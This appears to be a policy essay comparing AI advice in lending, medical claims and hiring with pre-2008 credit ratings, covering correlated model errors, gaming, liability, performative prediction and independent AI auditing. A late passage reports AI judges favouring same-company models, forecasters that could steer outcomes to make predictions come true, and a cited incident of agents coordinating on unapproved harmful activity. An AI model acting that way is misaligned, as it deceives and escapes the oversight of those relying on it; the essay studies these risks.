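By 2007 many separate rules and private contracts relied on the same three rating agencies, and a single downgrade could force many investors to sell at once. Reliance on consumer credit scores was nearly as widespread and concentrated. Lenders, investors, rating agencies and the two government-sponsored companies all used one firm's score, and many used the same cutoff.

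Credit scores never met the second condition. A score matters most when a lender makes or sells a loan. If the borrower's score falls two years later, the investor who owns her mortgage does not have to sell it. A flaw in the score could lead lenders to approve many bad loans, but it could not by itself cause widespread forced sales. Fannie Mae has also reduced the score's official role by choosing to rely on its own model.

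Desktop Underwriter is more like the internal risk models that Basel II let large banks use than like a credit rating, because Fannie Mae owns the model, writes the rule that uses it and bears much of the cost if it fails.

A WISeR decision binds the claims contractor as tightly as any rating-based rule bound a bank, but each decision affects one patient, and the pilot covers few procedures in six states. Doctors there can't shop for a lenient reviewer because CMS assigns one company to each area. The companies' wider reach is harder to judge. CMS chose firms that already did similar work for other insurers, so a fault in their software could affect those insurers' patients too. CMS can also extend the pilot to more places and treatments. A June 2025 planning document released by EFF lists cancer treatment, MRI scans and air ambulances as possible additions.

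## How far the comparison with AI advice holds and what safeguards it suggests

Mortgage ratings did so much damage because several weaknesses came together. AI advice shares some of them and avoids others.

| Weakness in ratings | Position of AI advice | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Delegation by officials | Better so far | The binding uses are still narrow |
| Fixed thresholds | Better on forced sales | Most outputs take effect only once |
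| Payment by an interested party | Better where users pay | The fee need not depend on the answer |
| Shared errors | Worse | Different models often fail on the same cases |
| Gaming by those assessed | Unknown, possibly worse | Testing many versions of an application is cheap |
| Weak liability | Unknown | Court decisions on ratings point both ways |
| Difficult exit | Better for changing supplier, unknown for doing without | Rival models are available but may share flaws |

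Researchers have measured shared errors directly. Most of the other entries rest on a few cases or on reasoning from the ratings record.

### Delegation, thresholds and payment

By 2007, hundreds of rules and private contracts gave force to ratings. The binding uses of credit scores and AI reviews are narrower, such as one company's loan purchases or a Medicare pilot in six states. Government auditors objected to the Medicare pilot in its first year, whereas Congress overlooked the SEC's 1975 rule when it held hearings on ratings in 1976. But officials who are short of staff have the same reasons to delegate as the SEC had, so these advantages may not last.

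People can also defer to advice that no rule requires. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) looked for signs of this on Metaculus, a website where people forecast public events, using 179 questions that were open both before and after the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. The crowd's forecasts moved towards those of AI models, but movement towards the true outcomes explained the shift. The study had only about a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated, and Metaculus forecasters are unusually skilled, so the result is weak evidence about how a loan officer or a pension trustee would behave.

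An AI model can report a probability instead of a letter grade, but a small difference can still change the outcome if users set a cutoff. Credit scores are finely graded too, and lenders still drew a line at 620. A bond downgrade can force investors to sell, but most of these AI outputs take effect once, when a lender approves a loan or Medicare assesses a claim, so a later change does not force a sale.

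A threshold can instead harm people who fall below it everywhere. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) simulated firms that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If 20 firms chose at random, 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each firm ranked applicants with a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Some of those applicants were presumably unsuited to the job, so error does not explain the whole difference.

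The way users pay for AI advice could make it more reliable than credit ratings were. A lender that subscribes to an AI service for its own use pays the same fee whatever the answer, and two studies found that ratings paid for by investors were more accurate than ratings paid for by issuers. But users do not always want accuracy. An insurer has a reason to choose an AI model that produces low risk estimates if they let it hold less capital, just as insurers had a reason to choose lenient ratings. Medicare uses its AI reviews itself, and it pays the reviewers only when they turn a request down.

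### Shared errors

Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 language models. On one set of exam-style questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the one-third expected from random choice. On another set, the figures were 42% and 13%. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when different companies had built them on different designs.

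Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found the same pattern in recent models. They asked GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which come from different companies, to pick the better of two answers in 400 cases where the right choice was known. The models were right 91% to 93% of the time, but the correlation between their errors was 0.56.

The chance that two advisers are both wrong is p² + ρp(1 − p), where p is each adviser's chance of error and ρ is the correlation between their errors. This is the same formula that gave the risk of the senior claim on two bonds. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) uses a general version of it for AI models that check one another. The table applies the formula to two advisers that are each wrong 8% of the time.

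| Error correlation (ρ) | Both wrong | Chance that the second adviser exposes the first one's mistake |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6% | 92% |
| 0.25 | 2.5% | 69% |
| 0.56 | 4.8% | 40% |
| 1 | 8% | 0% |

Adding a third adviser does not solve the problem of shared errors. In the ratings-shopping example, a bank's chance of getting two wrong AAA ratings from three agencies was 22% when the agencies erred independently and 30% when they always erred together. If three AI models were each wrong 8% of the time and their errors were independent, the majority would be wrong in only 1.8% of cases. In Hossain and colleagues' test, the majority was wrong in 6.7% of cases, barely better than one model alone.

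They summarise the loss as an effective number of advisers, n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ), which is 1.4 for the three models. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimates that a larger panel, with nine models from seven families, provided only about two independent votes. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), ten copies of one model were equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters, and a market of those copies was no more accurate than a single copy.

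A majority vote among AI models can discard the best advice. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on legal questions. The best model was right 90.5% of the time and the majority vote 84.3%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. The models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) argue that such figures can mislead because some questions are harder than others, and even two unrelated students will both fail the hardest questions in an exam. When they allowed for difficulty, much of the excess agreement between models disappeared. But they had to estimate difficulty from the models' own failures, so a mistake that all the models share looks like a hard question. Hossain and colleagues instead measured difficulty using a separate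 group of weaker models, and on their main test the correlation among the strong models hardly changed.

The dispute matters for deciding whether a different model would help, but it matters less to someone who already has two wrong answers, because the second opinion didn't help her, whatever the reason.

Spiro found an average error correlation of 0.77 among three older AI models on 568 forecasting questions, and cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. Nobody measured the rating agencies' errors in the same way, so a direct comparison with them isn't possible. A general-purpose model could also repeat one flaw across lending, hiring and medicine at once, whereas the agencies' worst errors stayed within structured finance.

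### Gaming, liability and exit

Banks could run the agencies' software before they asked for a rating. A loan applicant with access to the same AI model as her lender could likewise test her application before submitting it. If each wording of a weak application has an independent 10% chance of passing, she has a 65% chance of finding one that passes in ten tries. A lender can prevent this by keeping its model secret, but then outsiders cannot check the model either.

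Some adaptation is harmless or useful. A borrower who pays off a credit card to raise her score may also become less likely to default. *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (2025) surveys research on both gaming and improvement. Which prevails depends on whether the things a model rewards cause good outcomes, and that varies by use.

In the ratings cases, American courts gave private ratings less free-speech protection, and they might treat AI advice the same way because it usually goes to one customer. But their test of whether the agency genuinely believed its rating would be hard to apply to an AI model, because there may be no analyst who formed a view of the case. Under that test, a customer would probably have to show that the company knew of a defect in the model. The Australian test, whether a competent agency could have issued the rating,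 would be easier to apply.

Leaving a single AI supplier looks easier than abandoning credit ratings was. Fannie Mae replaced its minimum credit score with its own risk model in a software update, although the minimum of 620 had lasted about thirty years. Switching suppliers also helps little if the rival model makes the same mistakes. Giving up AI advice altogether could be even harder for an organisation that no longer employs people who can do the work.

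### When a forecast changes the outcome

Mennillo and Sinclair object to scoring the agencies' accuracy because a downgrade can help to cause a default, and this objection also applies to AI. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls a prediction performative when it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. For example, *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) notes that the estimates published by Zillow, a property website, affect what houses sell for.

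Developers usually train a model to make small errors on a fixed body of past cases. With performative predictions the cases depend on the model. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) gives the resulting measure of error, called performative risk:

performative risk of f = average of loss(f(x), y), over cases (x, y) drawn from D(f)

Here f is the model, x is the information it is given about a case, and y is the outcome. The loss measures how far the forecast was from the outcome. D(f) is the set of cases that arise when people act on f's forecasts, so a developer who changes the model also changes the data used to evaluate it.

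Suppose 6% of a group of borrowers would default if a lender ignored a model's forecasts of their default rate. The lender charges more interest when the forecast is higher, which pushes some borrowers into default. Suppose the default rate is then 6% plus 0.4 times the forecast. A model trained on the old data forecasts 6%, and 8.4% of borrowers default. The developer retrains it to forecast 8.4%, and the default rate rises to 9.4%. Repeated retraining brings both the forecast and the default rate to 10%, where they stay.

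Perdomo and colleagues call such a resting point performatively stable and work out when retraining will reach one. In this example the final forecasts are perfectly accurate, so a supervisor who checked accuracy alone would find nothing wrong, even though four borrowers in every hundred defaulted only because of the forecast.

A forecast can also prevent the outcome it predicts. If a warning that a patient may fall leads nurses to watch her closely, and she doesn't fall, the warning looks like a mistake. In other cases nobody learns the outcome, as when a lender rejects an applicant and never finds out whether she would have repaid.

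### Testing advice on past cases

Many uses of AI can be tested far better than ratings could. Defaults on AAA bonds are too rare to show quickly whether the ratings were right. An AI system that reviews thousands of similar claims can be tested on claims that experts have already decided, and its errors can show up within weeks.

Spiro's study shows how scoring AI forecasts against outcomes can be useful and how it can mislead. It scored three AI models by the average squared gap between forecast and outcome. A perfect score is zero, and a constant forecast of 50% scores 0.25. The models scored between 0.16 and 0.18, much worse than the human crowd's 0.08. But some of the answers may have been in their training data. Spiro flagged 27% of the questions as likely leaks, and without them the models scored between 0.21 and 0.25, in some cases hardly better than a constant guess. These corrected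 scores may understate the models' skill, because the filter removed questions that all three models had answered correctly with great confidence, and some of those may have been easy.

Past cases are a poor guide to rare disasters. An AI model tested on the years before the housing crash would have looked as safe as the agencies' models did.

The rating agencies were slow to update their models, but AI companies may alter a model soon after someone has tested it. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn in *Frontier AI Auditing* that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks.

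Outsiders could read the agencies' criteria and work out what a CDO model would do, but the reasons behind a large AI model's answer are much harder to inspect. Gorbett and colleagues trained simple detectors to read 15 models' verdicts from their internal activity instead of their written answers. The share of false claims that two models both accepted fell from 13% to 9% because accuracy improved, but the remaining errors overlapped as much as before.

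An AI adviser might also favour an outcome of its own, which no rating model did. Mild favouritism needs no intention. Kim and colleagues found that models used as judges overstated the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from the same company. More troublingly, *Performative Prediction* (2023) describes how a forecaster can do well by steering outcomes as well as by predicting them. A system rewarded for accuracy might therefore gain by recommending whatever makes its forecasts come true.

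Brundage and colleagues include the pursuit of wrong goals among the risks that auditors should examine, and outside assessors already test whether models tend to act deceptively. The danger is easiest to see in AI agents, which can act themselves. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) cites a 2026 hacking incident in which hundreds of agents coordinated on harmful activity that no operator had approved. An AI that only gives advice cannot do this directly, but it gains some of an agent's power when a rule requires people to follow its advice.

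### Who checks the adviser and who pays the checker

AI advice can avoid a conflict of interest when users pay for it, but the same conflict arises when models are assessed, because AI companies often choose and pay the assessors. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) directly compares this arrangement with banks paying for ratings before 2008. An independent verification organization is an expert body that assesses whether an AI system meets set criteria. It has a reason to be lenient if companies can choose among such organizations.

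Brundage and colleagues use the term "auditee pays" for arrangements in which a company pays for its own assessment. They report that AI assessors are funded mainly by philanthropy and AI companies, and suggest other funding sources, including insurers, a fund run by a regulator, business customers and an industry levy. They do not recommend one, because there is little evidence on which works best. Several of them work for organisations that assess AI companies and would benefit from more auditing, which makes their decision not to endorse a payment model more credible.

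Some consider insurers a promising safeguard because an insurer loses money if it misjudges a risk. The financial crisis is a reason for caution, since AIG and the bond insurers had the same incentive and still guaranteed huge amounts of CDO debt.

Kalkar and colleagues prefer a compulsory fund. AI companies would pay fees into it, and a separate administrator would choose, assign and pay the assessors. They point to the fees that drug companies have paid since 1992 towards the US regulator's reviews of their products. The plan resembles Senator Franken's proposal for assigning rating agencies, which the SEC never adopted.

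An Illinois law signed in July 2026 requires large frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, to undergo annual independent audits from 2028. It is the first state law to do so, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). Kalkar and colleagues report that auditors must be "financially independent" of the developers. The strength of this requirement depends largely on how the state interprets it, since an auditor that owns no shares in a developer can still rely on its fees. The audits also concern catastrophic risks, so a developer could pass one while its model gave poor advice about loans or medical claims.

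Evaluators can depend on AI companies for access as well as money. In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI committed to giving outside evaluators access similar to that of employees. This lets evaluators see much more, but Brundage and colleagues point out that assessors who need a company's cooperation to test its next model may avoid findings that would upset it. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) make a related point about computers and access to models. They report that Kenya's AI safety institute wrote tasks and translated data for a joint international test in 2025, but they found no record of it running the models. An evaluator that doesn't run the models may be unable to repeat a test whose result it doubts.

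Government inspectors would avoid some of these problems. Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Public vs Private Bodies*, compared nine American auditing systems, including those for aircraft and medical software. Public bodies did more of the auditing where failures could badly hurt outsiders, where the information was sensitive and where a few firms dominated. Stein and colleagues therefore want public bodies to run the most sensitive AI tests themselves, which could take hundreds of staff. Their study shows who does the auditing in each industry but doesn't measure how well the auditors do it.

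### Safeguards and their costs

Rules can make the consequences of advice change gradually instead of all at once at a cut-off. Suppose approval is worth $5,000 to an applicant and requires a score of 620. One extra point is then worth the full $5,000 to someone with a score of 619. If the benefit instead rises evenly over 100 points, each point is worth $50, so neither a small error nor a small manipulation matters much. However, a graded rule is more complicated, and officials must justify the benefit it gives at every score. It also gives many more people a small incentive to raise their scores. Some decisions, such as whether to operate on a patient, cannot be graded this way.

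A rule that calls for a second source should require evidence that the two sources make different mistakes, not just that they are different brands. Gorbett and colleagues found that, by one method, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation of their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. By another method, that share rose slightly. Tieman and Markou studied 38 models from 20 providers. Panels of five selected for variety gave 11.4 wrong majority answers per 100 questions, compared with 12.7 for equally capable panels chosen at random.

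A person, a simple formula or a direct measurement may add more than another language model, as the bank capital formula does when it counts borrowers who are behind on their payments. But variety can reduce accuracy. Hossain and colleagues added five weaker models to six strong ones, which doubled the effective number of advisers from 1.9 to 3.8. The mixed panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the best three models alone.

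Approvals of AI advisers should expire on a fixed date, or sooner if the company substantially changes the model. Otherwise they can outlast their purpose, as the SEC's six-month relief for Ford did. Brundage and colleagues want audit findings to lapse automatically once their assumptions no longer hold. Repeated testing is expensive, which could favour large companies. Expiry dates should also be staggered, because reassessing many approvals at once could cause a shock like the mass downgrades of July 2007.

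Those being assessed should not choose or pay their assessors directly. A common fund would achieve this, but like Franken's plan for rating agencies, it would guarantee assessors work regardless of how well they did it. The fund's administrator would therefore have to recheck a sample of each assessor's work.

Liability should increase with how far the advice determines the decision. A company whose output users may freely ignore could be liable only for dishonesty, while one whose output decides a case could owe the standard of care that the Australian court applied to S&P. A federal discussion draft from June 2026 goes the other way. According to Kalkar and colleagues, it would protect licensed verifiers of AI models from lawsuits except over willful misconduct. Verifiers would then have both official status and legal protection, as rating agencies once did under American rules. Stronger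 liability, however, may make advisers too cautious, as happened with corporate ratings after the Dodd-Frank Act, or lead them to refuse to take part.

The rating agencies could make the SEC back down in 2010 because it had no alternative ready. A rule that relies on AI advice therefore needs a fallback that officials have already tried under realistic conditions. Automatic approval, which one Medicare contractor proposed when its software was not ready, avoids delays but removes the check. Human reviewers preserve the check, but officials must pay and train people whom the AI was supposed to replace and give them enough real cases to stay competent. Officials should also decide how strict the fallback will be before they need it, or they may loosen the rule when they switch, as insurance regulators did when they replaced ratings of mortgage securities.
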